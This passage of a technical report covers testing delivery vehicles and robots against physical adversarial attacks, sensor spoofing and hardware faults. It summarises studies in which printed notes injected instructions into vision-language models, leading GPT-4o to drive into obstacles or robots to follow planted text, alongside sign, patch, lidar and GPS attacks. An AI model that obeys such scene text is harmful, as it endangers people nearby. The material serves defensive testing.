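Dependence therefore helps somebody who wants to hide a sign and hurts somebody who wants to fake one.

A hiding pattern's success at the distance where it works least well matters as much as its average success. Wang, Xie and colleagues printed hiding patterns, measured how often they fooled the detectors they had been made for at each distance, and calculated the effect of sign memory. One pattern worked 56.8 percent of the time on average but only 10 percent of the time at 5 to 10 metres, and its calculated success with sign memory was 6.6 percent. The strongest pattern fell from 87.1 to 45.1 percent. The figures with sign memory come from a formula,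 not from tests on vehicles. The formula treats moments as independent even when they are as little as a twentieth of a second apart, so it probably makes hiding look harder than it is.

The test speed had a similar effect. At 5 miles an hour a vehicle takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, and at 30 miles an hour it takes just over two. If the system gets one independent chance a second to detect the sign, a sticker that defeats each chance 90 percent of the time would hide the sign in 25 percent of slow passes and 81 percent of fast ones. A company that tested only at parking-lot speed could greatly underestimate how often the sticker would work at higher speeds.

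But sign memory can't be the whole explanation. The one vehicle without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only vehicle the researchers fooled had it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, which seems about right. The manufacturers' detectors may also differ from the public ones the attackers practised on.

### False signs disguised as ordinary pictures

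Newer work suggests that attackers do better with false signs, as would be expected if memory makes them easier to plant. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like advertisements or street art but that a detector reads as traffic signs. Outdoors, at up to 30 metres, the posters fooled a detector in 83.3 percent of video frames. The false speed limit sign worked in almost any light, while the false stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4 percent of frames in sunshine to 47.8 percent at night.

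The team then drove two commercial vehicles past posters of a speed limit or a children-crossing sign, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the sign memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the display in 97 percent of runs. This is much higher than the 6.67 percent for hiding attacks, as expected with sign memory, but the attacks and signs also differed, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of memory.

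These tests do not show what a vehicle would do next, because an observer in the back seat scored each pass from the display. The evidence about braking comes from a simulator, where the vehicle stopped for the false stop sign in all 10 runs but never for older kinds of poster. The detector recognised the older posters only at close range, too late to affect the vehicle's decision.

The disguise also did not convince most viewers. Of 121 people who looked at the images, 21 percent thought they saw a real sign, and 41 percent thought the picture was something they might come across in daily life.

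### Text that a robot takes as an instruction

Some newer robots plan with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes out what to do next. These models can read, so an attacker may need only a legible note in front of the camera, rather than an optimised pattern, if the model treats the note as an instruction. This problem is known as prompt injection.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle and photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in about 4 percent of cases. This rose to 88 percent with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93 percent with a sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17 percent to 54 percent with the sign on the obstacle and 42 percent with it beside the obstacle. In some cases, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned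 the danger of a collision and then gave the sign as a reason to go ahead. The researchers scored the model's decisions on photographs, not collisions. In a separate simulation, a drone that had always landed on a clear roof chose a roof covered in debris in 92 percent of runs once a sign there recommended it.

A larger experiment with a robot arm found lower rates. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, placed 20 different notes on a table where the robot was to sort fruit and vegetables. They asked three models for plans based on photographs of the table, but the arm never moved. The notes redirected 27.0 percent of plans from GPT-4o, 29.4 percent from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent from Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting in the same place never redirected a plan, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels. When an attack succeeded,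 the model's reasoning almost always mentioned the note, so the models had read it correctly but given it too much authority.

Spelling out the sorting rules in the robot's orders made GPT-4o and Gemini easier to mislead, apparently because the notes could then replace a specific rule. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the attacks' low success rate on Qwen mainly to its weaker attention to text in the scene, and warn that a more prominent note might succeed more often. They also report that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in a fifth of the failed attacks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain the low rate.

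They tried three simple defences, with these rates of successful attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ask the model to check the plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Cover all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering all the text works well for sorting plastic fruit, but it would be useless for a robot that has to read medicine labels or a driverless vehicle that must obey a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication has a similar limit. A household robot can learn whose orders to accept, but a vehicle on a public street cannot know in advance who will need to direct it.

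Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested models on helpful and misleading signs together. They found that seven models either ignored useful signs or followed harmful ones, and that six existing defences discarded too many useful signs. Their own defence separates reading the scene from deciding what to do. They report that it keeps over 95 percent of helpful signs and cuts the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 percent. Other researchers have yet to show that it works against attackers who know how it works.

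A survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), argues that designers should decide which of a system's actions text in the scene can change, and that sorting text into malicious and harmless does not solve the problem. Limiting the effect of text seems more promising for the delivery fleet than sorting it. The company could let written signs slow a vehicle, stop it or change its route, but never cancel a stop for an obstacle that other software has detected. This rule would have overridden the decision to proceed in the small-vehicle experiment. Anyone could still stop a delivery vehicle with a printed sign, so the company would need to decide how a vehicle stops safely and how it gets moving again.

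### Patches against robot arms

A patch that contains no readable text can also disrupt a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot's movements directly. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a fixed patch using only the first 40 frames of a task. In simulation, the robot then failed 72 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the type of task. Older methods limited to the same 40 frames caused it to fail 46 to 62 percent of the time. The attacker could not control the robot but had internal information from the model, which an outsider might not be able to get. The team also reports reduced task success on real robots.

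Other researchers are looking for a patch they don't have to redesign for each task. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes one pattern trained over random placements so that it keeps working as the viewpoint and scene change. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports tests of a shared patch on four sets of tasks and five robot models, in which the robot's movements changed the next camera image. These tests are more realistic than scoring single images, because the robot can recover from a bad movement or make it worse.

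Some research on physical attacks relies on simulation. Li and colleagues list 14 attacks on visual perception as physical, but for four of them the only test data listed come from a driving simulator or a game engine. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) simulated a printed notice by adding its text directly to the model's input, and describes its success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the words. Simulated attacks are useful for finding weaknesses cheaply, but they are poor evidence of how often an attack would work in a real kitchen or on a real street.

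### Defences and their costs

In adversarial training, developers create attack patterns against their own model, add them to the training images while keeping the correct labels, and repeat as the model improves. This slows training. It also usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, because the model learns to rely less on details that are informative but easy to manipulate.

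Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. If adversarial training raised the miss rate of the delivery fleet's cameras from 1 in 1,000 pedestrians to 1.5 in 1,000, they would miss about 550 more people a year, in return for protection against an attack that might never happen. Before accepting that trade, the company would want to know how many of those people the lidar would still detect. The protection is also strongest against the kinds of pattern used in training, so a model trained on stickers may still misread a generated poster.

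A certified patch defence can guarantee that no patch up to a given size will change the model's answer for an image. In one design, the model classifies 100 narrow strips of the image separately, and each result counts as a vote. Suppose a patch of the given size can touch at most 15 strips. At worst, it moves 15 votes from the right answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 30. If "stop sign" leads by more than 30 votes, no patch of that size can change the result, whatever is printed on it. With a smaller lead, such as 20, the defence guarantees nothing. Because each strip shows very little of a sign, the vote is less accurate on normal images than a model that classifies the whole image at once, and 100 classifications take longer than one. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger patches, such as a poster that is itself the whole false sign.

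Consistency checks over time are cheaper. The vehicle could store a sign only after detecting it in at least three of 10 moments, instead of after one detection. In the earlier example, if the moments are independent, this cuts the chance of accepting the false sign from 65 to 7 percent, but raises the chance that the sticker hides the real sign from 35 to 93 percent. The company has to decide which mistake is worse for each type of sign. For a stop sign, it could ease this tradeoff by also checking a map. A stricter rule can also cause mistakes when there is no attack. If a parked truck blocks the view for all but two of the 10 moments, the vehicle ignores a real sign.

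Attackers can adapt to any of these defences. Morgulis and colleagues write that early defences looked promising against existing attacks until Carlini and Wagner introduced a stronger method that broke every defence published by then. Many of those defences had made the model's errors harder for existing attacks to find by optimisation, but had not removed them. An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the optimisation and search for a pattern that defeats both the model and the defence.

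Most of the newer defences have not yet faced that kind of test. Samarakoon and colleagues tested theirs on the same 20 notes they had used to measure the problem, and leave optimised notes to future work. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that in simulation their defence restores much of the performance lost to their own patch, but it may not stop an attacker who designs a new patch to get around it.

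### A test protocol for the whole vehicle or robot

The delivery company needs to know whether a vehicle stops where it should, which a detector's score on single frames does not measure. It could test this on a closed track as follows.

1. Define failure by what the vehicle does. For a hidden stop sign, it fails if it enters the junction without stopping. For a false one, it fails if it brakes hard enough to endanger a vehicle behind. Each pass counts once, however many frames the camera records.
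2. Search in simulation with the fleet's actual software, including its sign memory and planner, to find the patterns, distances and lighting that cause the most trouble. Then print the worst cases and test them on the track. Report the two sets of results separately.
3. Run each altered sign alongside an unaltered sign, an empty road and a harmless poster of the same size. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell whether the pattern caused a failure or the vehicle would have made the same mistake anyway.
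4. Cover the speeds and lighting in the operating conditions, and clear the sign memory between passes.
5. Include signs that the vehicle ought to obey, such as a road worker's handwritten detour, and count it as a failure if a defence makes the vehicle ignore them.
6. Give a separate team full knowledge of the defences and time to design new attacks. Keep the patterns that work confidential until the company has fixed the weakness.

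The vehicle should log what the detector reported, what the memory stored, what the planner decided and when the brakes responded. If the detector misses a sign but the vehicle stops anyway because of its map, the run counts as a success, but engineers can see from the log that only the map prevented a failure. They can then repeat the test at a junction where the map is out of date.

For a robot arm, the same protocol means letting the arm move, at reduced force and with nobody in reach. A test that uses only a photograph counts an attack as successful whether the resulting plan would put fruit in the wrong basket or swing the arm into a person. When the arm carries out the plan, a force limit or a separate collision check might stop only the dangerous movement.

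A modest test of road signs would use five displays, three speeds and three kinds of light, with 10 passes of each combination, for a total of 450 passes. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed more than two hours for 42 passes with each vehicle model. At that pace, the company would need at least 21 hours on the track, spread over several days to get the right light. It would also have to repeat at least the most revealing passes whenever it updated the perception model.

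## Testing sensors against interference, spoofing and bad weather

Unlike printed patterns, interference and bad weather corrupt the sensor's reading before it reaches the model. Jamming drowns out the real signal, while spoofing sends the sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Fog, dirt and glare can cause many of the same bad readings without an attacker.

### Cameras and microphones

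Low sun can push a camera's pixels to their maximum value, and a splash of mud hides the same part of every image. An attacker can dazzle the camera with a laser, project a false picture, or disturb its electronics with radio waves. Some cameras use a small motion sensor to steady the image. Ultrasound can shake that sensor so that the camera corrects for movement that isn't happening and blurs the picture.

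Wind and motor noise can mask the speech a microphone is meant to pick up. An attacker can also use ultrasound or a laser to send the microphone a voice command that nobody nearby hears.

Lu, Chen and colleagues tested six camera attacks and two microphone attacks on four vision-language-action models in *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026). They simulated the attacks on four sets of manipulation tasks, then repeated them on a real robot arm with commercial cameras.

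In the simulator, the damage depended heavily on the model. The strongest laser dazzle cut OpenVLA's success rate on one set of tasks from 84.7 percent to zero, while π0's fell from 96.8 percent to 57. Lu and colleagues attribute π0's resilience to its use of several cameras.

The real arm did much worse. Each model tried to move a block ten times under each of six camera attacks. Together, the four models succeeded in 12 of these 240 attempts, compared with 33 of 40 without interference. π0 had 11 of the 12 successes under attack, nine of them under the two attacks that add coloured stripes to the image.

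In the paper's tests with projected light, models that did well in the simulator mostly failed on the arm, although the paper describes strong agreement between the two. Under the strongest simulated projection, three of the models still completed at least 94 percent of the same set of tasks. On the arm, those three models succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts. The simulated projection may have been too mild, or the models may have been more fragile on the arm because the team had adapted them to it with only one hour of demonstrations.

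The microphone results are harder to interpret. A spoofed instruction not to move stopped OpenVLA-OFT in all ten real attempts, while π0 and π0-fast each moved the block in nine of ten. Moving the block counts as robustness in this test, but a model that ignores a false order to stay still might also ignore a genuine one.

As a defence, the researchers used adversarial training, with attacked images making up 30 percent of the data. OpenVLA's success rate under medium ultrasound blur rose from almost nothing to between 8 and 67 percent, depending on the tasks. It improved much less against an attack that cuts and misjoins images, reaching only 3.4 percent on one set of tasks. The researchers report that the training reduced performance on clean images by about 3 percent, though the average drop in their tables is nearer 1.4 percentage points. They tested the defence only in simulation and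 only on the kinds of attack used in training.

### Lidar from 2019 to the newest units

A lidar calculates distance as d = ct/2, where t is the laser pulse's round-trip time and c is the speed of light, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves a point by 15 metres.

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and on the way back. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which only 5 percent of a light beam is left. If visibility is 100 metres, the echo from a pedestrian 50 metres away has travelled 100 metres and returns at about a twentieth of its strength in clear air. Raindrops add extra echoes, and a wet road can reflect the pulse away from the sensor.

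Researchers had shown by 2017 that a laser could add false points to a lidar's readings. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested how driving software would respond, using Baidu's open-source Apollo software and a Velodyne VLP-16, a common lidar at the time. At first, the false points covered too narrow an angle for Apollo to detect an obstacle. The team then searched for arrangements of points that Apollo's model would accept as an obstacle about 5 metres ahead, and succeeded about 75 percent of the time. The search required full knowledge of the model, and the team demonstrated the resulting emergency stop only in a simulator.

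Better equipment later made the search unnecessary. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's scan, enough to draw a whole car. But they could not draw a chosen shape on any other lidar they tested. Newer units either randomise the timing of their pulses or code them, for example by sending pairs with a varying gap and accepting only echoes with the same gap.

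Randomised timing scatters the false points over random distances. In calculations using the measured timing, a fake car fooled most detectors no more than 34 percent of the time on average, compared with at least 88 percent without randomisation. A code as complex as the one Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured reduced the success rate by only 3 percent on average. They suggest that manufacturers designed these codes to stop lidars from interfering with each other rather than to block attackers.

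Neither method keeps an attacker's light out of the sensor. When the researchers flooded one randomised lidar with pulses, its image no longer showed the shape of the laboratory. An attacker could therefore still hide a real car, though they could no longer make a fake one appear.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, took this hiding attack to a private road and presented the results in 2025. They drove a car with a commercial lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a device at the roadside attacked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. These are the results at 60 km/h:

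| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised lidar: detected without attack | Randomised lidar: attack success | Coded lidar: detected without attack | Coded lidar: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |

With the randomised lidar, the detector almost always found the pedestrian when there was no attack and almost never did during one. The researchers give a braking distance of 20 metres at this speed, not counting reaction time.

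The coded lidar's figures at 20 to 30 metres provide very little evidence about the attack, because the detector already missed the pedestrian about half the time without interference. The 50 percent success rate may therefore reflect no effect. The comparison also involves two different detectors, so it does not isolate the benefit of the code.

In a separate test at walking pace, a driverless vehicle with an older lidar hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. Another attack made the vehicle stop for a nonexistent wall at speeds of up to 15 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues could not safely run the vehicle under its own control at higher speeds. They also assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, and they note that robotaxi companies may have their own defences.

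Randomised lidar pulses may help prevent an attacker from drawing false shapes without protecting the sensor from jamming. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes an attack on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, recommends them as an effective defence against added points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites evidence that neither randomised pulses nor current codes prevent serious failures under jamming, such as missed pedestrians. It proposes recovering the scene from the full record of returning light, because a jammed lidar's false points look statistically the same as real ones.

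A stronger code would help the lidar reject light that isn't its own. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip that varies its code at random with every shot, so an attacker who knows the design still can't predict the next pulse. Eye safety limits how many pulses a code can use, because doubling the pulses at the same strength doubles the laser power, and weaker pulses shorten the lidar's range.

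Jamming is easier to detect than to undo. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that the scrambled picture has a distinctive random pattern, and suggest that the vehicle should at least slow down when this pattern appears. Slowing down would not prevent an attacker from halting traffic, but it would give the other sensors more time to find a hidden pedestrian.

### Radar and inertial sensors

Radar calculates distance from the delay of reflected radio waves and speed from their change in frequency. Fog and light rain weaken these waves much less than they weaken lidar pulses. But radar gives a coarser picture, and metal surfaces can create strong or misplaced echoes. Other radars can interfere unintentionally, as Uber found with the two sets of radar on its test car. An attacker can drown out the echo or send a false one. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues cite earlier work showing weaknesses in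 automotive radar, so radar still needs interference tests even though it tolerates fog.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, so radio jamming does not affect them. Their main weakness is that small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error b causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², the position error is half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute, and about 16 kilometres after half an hour. Temperature changes and vibration can make b larger.

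Sound can also shake the tiny moving parts inside these sensors. In the robot-arm tests, the arm succeeded in only one attempt in 40 under the ultrasound attack on image stabilisation. A sensible test for the delivery fleet would be to vibrate the inertial unit on a bench and check whether the vehicle detects that the unit's readings disagree with the movement measured from its wheels and cameras.

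### Satellite navigation

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. In a city, the signals bounce off buildings and arrive late, which can shift the calculated position by many metres. Solar storms can also drown out the signals. *SoK* (2022), a review of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, calls GPS spoofing more mature than other kinds of spoofing. Large-scale GPS spoofing has now been recorded in aviation.

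According to the airline association IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the rate of GPS signal losses recorded by aircraft doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 57.1 in 2025. Most of the increase came before 2025, since the 2024 rate was already 56.1. The 2025 figure is provisional, and natural causes can also contribute to the losses. IATA's data include about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights from August 2021 to December 2025.

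Interference is much worse in some regions. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) describes a report in which Sweden and five neighbouring countries blamed Russian jamming and spoofing for disrupting nearly 123,000 flights from January to April 2025. In April, more than 27 percent of flights in the region experienced interference. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, updated its warning in July 2026 and listed 43 affected flight regions in one week's data.

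Incident reports suggest a steeper rise than the aircraft data. According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, reported jamming incidents rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing incidents by 193 percent. The rate of signal losses rose by 43 percent over the same period. Greater willingness to report may explain part of the gap, because most events go unreported. Pilots report between 2.6 and 8.1 percent of events, according to workshop slides from ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency.

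Satellite positioning can remain unreliable after spoofing ends. The same slides report on 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea. About 74 percent broadcast a good position again once they left the area, but about 10 percent still reported no position integrity when they reached oceanic airspace. IATA found that recovery can take more than 30 minutes. A delivery vehicle should therefore not rely on its satellite position again just because the interference has stopped.

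Aviation's interference rates do not apply to city streets. An aircraft at altitude has a clear line of sight to powerful transmitters far away, while buildings shield a van from many of them. But the van may drive close to a small jammer that somebody carries to avoid being tracked. IATA lists such jammers among the possible sources of interference.

### Checking each reading against a prediction

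A vehicle can predict its next position from its last position, speed and steering. The difference between this prediction and a new satellite reading is known as the residual, r. If σ is the normal standard deviation of the residual, the check calculates the score

s = r²/σ².

A reading 3 metres off, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, scores 9. If normal errors follow a bell curve, only 5 percent of good readings score above 3.84, so a check with that threshold rejects this reading.

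A vehicle that checks ten times a second makes 360,000 checks in a 10-hour day, so a 5% false alarm rate means about 18,000 false alarms. To reduce that to about one a day, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 22, and the reading that was 3 metres off would then pass.

Requiring five alarms in a row at the original threshold works better if errors are independent. Five false alarms in a row then have a probability of 0.05⁵, which means about one every nine days per vehicle. The rule delays detection by less than half a second. But real errors are not independent, because a tall building, for example, can shift every reading while the vehicle is beside it. The company would therefore need to set the rule using data recorded on the streets where it operates.

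If two aircraft positions imply a physically impossible speed, EASA treats them as a possible sign of spoofing. This check catches a sudden jump, but a slow drift is harder to detect because each false reading moves the vehicle's position estimate partway toward it, and the vehicle bases its next prediction on that estimate.

Suppose the false position drifts by 5 centimetres per check, and the software corrects its estimate by a fifth of each residual. The residual settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 metres, which gives a score of only 0.06. After a minute the vehicle's estimate is about 30 metres off, and the drift itself has never set off the alarm.

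Averaging the residuals over time can reveal this drift. The random error in an average of n independent readings falls to σ/√n, so an offset of 0.25 metres reaches three standard deviations after 144 checks, or about 14 seconds. By then the position is 7 metres off. A drift ten times slower would take 24 minutes to reach the same level, and the position would be 72 metres off, so the vehicle also needs a reference that the satellite signal can't influence, such as landmarks that its lidar matches to a stored map.

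*D-SLAMSpoof* tested a defence against lidar spoofing that checks the position estimated from lidar against movement calculated from inertial sensors. The defence suppressed abrupt errors, but the best settings were hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

### When combining sensors helps

Software usually combines two position estimates by weighting each one by 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, so the more precise sensor counts for more. Two independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, combine into one with a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. However, the weights depend on each sensor's assumed accuracy, and a spoofed sensor may not appear any less accurate.

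Suppose an attacker shifts a delivery vehicle's satellite position by 20 metres while the receiver still reports a standard deviation of 1 metre. In clear weather, lidar map matching has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the satellite reading gets 1 percent of the weight and the combined position is 0.2 metres off. In heavy rain, the lidar's standard deviation rises to 2 metres, so the satellite reading gets 80 percent of the weight and the combined position is 16 metres off. The software would still report a standard deviation of 0.9 metres, which is lower than either sensor's.

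A residual check between the two sensors would catch this error. The difference of 20 metres gives a score of 20² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 80. But the score doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the vehicle needs a third source, such as the distance measured by its wheels.

For obstacles, the result depends on the rule for combining detections. The fault tree for the fleet assumed that the camera and lidar each independently miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The table shows the effect of jamming the lidar so that it misses every pedestrian.

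| Braking rule | Missed when both sensors work | Missed when the lidar is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects a pedestrian | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake only if both detect one | 1 in 500 | Everyone |

Braking when either the camera or the lidar detects something is safer for the pedestrian, but it lets a false echo in one sensor stop the vehicle. A reasonable compromise is to slow down as soon as either sensor detects something and use the extra time to check. Bad weather still weakens this protection. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 20 on a wet night and the lidar is jammed, the combined system also misses 1 in 20.

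Adding more sensors of the same type may not help much. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note that a vehicle's lidars probably cover mostly separate areas to avoid interfering with each other, so an attacker may need to jam only one. They think mixing sensor types helps but is far from sufficient, because researchers have found attacks on the other types too. Li and colleagues list the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

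### A test matrix for the fleet

The delivery company's tests should combine weather and interference, because a vehicle that handles each one alone may fail when they occur together. Each cell below gives the behaviour required to pass.

| Disturbance | Dry daylight | Heavy rain at night | Low sun and muddy sensor covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal service | Drive slowly enough to stop within detection range | Slow down and return for cleaning |
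| Camera dazzled | Slow down, use lidar and radar | Stop safely | Stop safely |
| Lidar jammed | Slow down, use camera and radar | Stop safely | Stop safely |
| Radar jammed | Continue with a warning logged | Slow down | Slow down |
| Satellite signal lost | Continue by map and wheels | Continue slowly for a limited distance | Continue slowly for a limited distance |
| Satellite position drifting | Reject it before leaving the lane | Reject it or stop before leaving the lane | Reject it or stop before leaving the lane |
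| Inertial sensor shaken | Detect the mismatch and slow down | Stop safely | Stop safely |

With 10 runs per cell, the matrix takes 210 runs. A dummy pedestrian should cross in some runs and not in others, so that the company can measure both missed pedestrians and needless stops. For drift, engineers should record how far off the position was when the vehicle rejected it, because the time to rejection does not show whether the vehicle was still in its lane.

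As with altered signs, the company can first search for the worst cases in software, by adding disturbances to recorded sensor data. The robot-arm results are a good reason to repeat those cases on a real vehicle. Broadcasting false satellite signals outdoors could mislead other people's receivers and is generally illegal, so the company should run those tests in a shielded hall.

Engineers should test the satellite drift in heavy rain early, since rain raised the position error from 0.2 to 16 metres in the example above. All 21 cells should use the same software and alarm thresholds. Otherwise engineers could loosen a threshold to stop false alarms in the rain and tighten it to catch the drift, and the fleet would pass every test with settings that no single vehicle can use at the same time.

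## Testing computing hardware against faults and induced errors

A vehicle with good sensor data can still make a wrong decision if its computer miscalculates. Many hardware faults stop the program or trigger an error message, but in silent data corruption, the hardware gives a wrong result with no error signal, and the software keeps using that result.

### Where silent errors come from

A particle of natural radiation can deposit charge in a chip, flipping a stored bit or disturbing one calculation. The fault is transient, so the next calculation on the same circuit comes out right. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent errors from transient faults as comparatively rare at ground level.

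Manufacturing defects and ageing cause permanent faults. Some chips have flaws that factory testing missed, and transistors slow with use until a signal arrives too late for the next step of a calculation. A permanent fault can still cause only intermittent errors, because a slow circuit may fail only when it is hot, runs at a certain voltage or processes certain numbers.

Software can also disturb memory. The main memory of a computer holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks and needs regular refreshing. If a program accesses one row of memory often enough, the neighbouring rows lose charge faster and some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change data that it has no permission to write. (Somebody with access to the equipment can also cause errors through its power supply or temperature.)

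Silent errors are now routine in the largest computing jobs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

### Why the position of the bit matters

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits e that set its scale, and ten fraction bits f that set its digits. Its value is normally

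(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

In the 16-bit floating-point format, 0.5 is stored with an exponent field of 14 and with its sign and fraction fields set to zero. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent field, which multiplies the number by 65,536.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
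| Last fraction bit | 0.5005 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point number shrinks the number if that bit is already 1, which is the case for anything of size 2 or more. Most weights in a neural network are much smaller than 2, so the flip usually makes them enormous. A number between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for a result with no valid value), both of which are at least easy to detect.

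Many models use bfloat16, a format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. In that format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults into a system to see the effects. The delivery company could use the following procedure to estimate how often a flipped bit in the perception model would make a vehicle miss a pedestrian.

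1. Choose the fault model. A flipped bit in an intermediate result affects one camera image, a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every image until the software reloads, and a defective circuit can return errors for years. Each needs its own set of runs.
2. Choose the layer of the network and the level of the simulation. Simulating the circuits is realistic but far too slow for a whole model. Changing numbers in the software is fast but may not resemble what real hardware does. Changing the inputs of individual processor instructions is a compromise.
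3. Draw a random sample of locations, bits and moments.
4. Fix the outcome classes in advance. Four useful ones are no change in the output, an error that the system detects, a changed output with the same driving decision, and a wrong driving decision with no alarm.
5. Compare each run with a fault-free run on the same input, after checking that two fault-free runs give identical results.

The sample size depends on the precision the company wants. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin E, it needs

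n = z²p(1 − p)/E²

runs, where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The worst case is p = 0.5, so a margin of one percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² = 9,604 runs. The size of the model makes almost no difference, provided that the draw is random. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, or 38,416.

A margin of one percentage point works well for common outcomes but is too wide for rare, dangerous ones. If 1 flip in 1,000 leads to a wrong driving decision, 9,604 runs will produce about ten examples. Sampling bits uniformly also uses most runs on bits that hardly matter, and only about 600 would flip the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number. The company would learn more by sampling each bit position separately and weighting the results by how often the hardware is likely to flip each one.

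### Silent errors in language-model training

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on hardware faults comes from language-model training. Each training step has a forward pass that computes the model's predictions, a backward pass that computes gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight, and an optimiser that updates the weights. An error in any of these operations can affect the finished model.

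Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's production tests because of silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine that ran the same training job, and fixed the order of operations so that healthy machines gave exactly the same results and any difference within a pair had to come from a hardware error.

On the worst machine, 2.9 percent of the values from one part of the forward pass were wrong, while three others made no errors in the same test. Errors tended to come in bursts. When the weights were reset after every step, the errors never changed the gradients by more than 5.1 percent of their overall size. When errors could accumulate, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, but the training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed nearly identical.

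Drift does not necessarily harm a model. The researchers also adapted Mistral-7B, a pretrained language model, to six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the models' answers differed no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one set of questions, one machine's loss jumped near the end of the job, and the resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8 percent right. Similar jumps earlier in the job on other machines did no lasting harm, because training had time to recover.

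Measuring the errors also seems to have suppressed them. The most detailed comparisons left the processors partly idle, and one machine that rarely made errors during these comparisons made them at every step under lighter monitoring. A hardware test that leaves processors partly idle could miss a defective machine for the same reason.

Fifteen machines are too few to show how harm depends on the error rate, so other researchers inject faults. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. They recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models.

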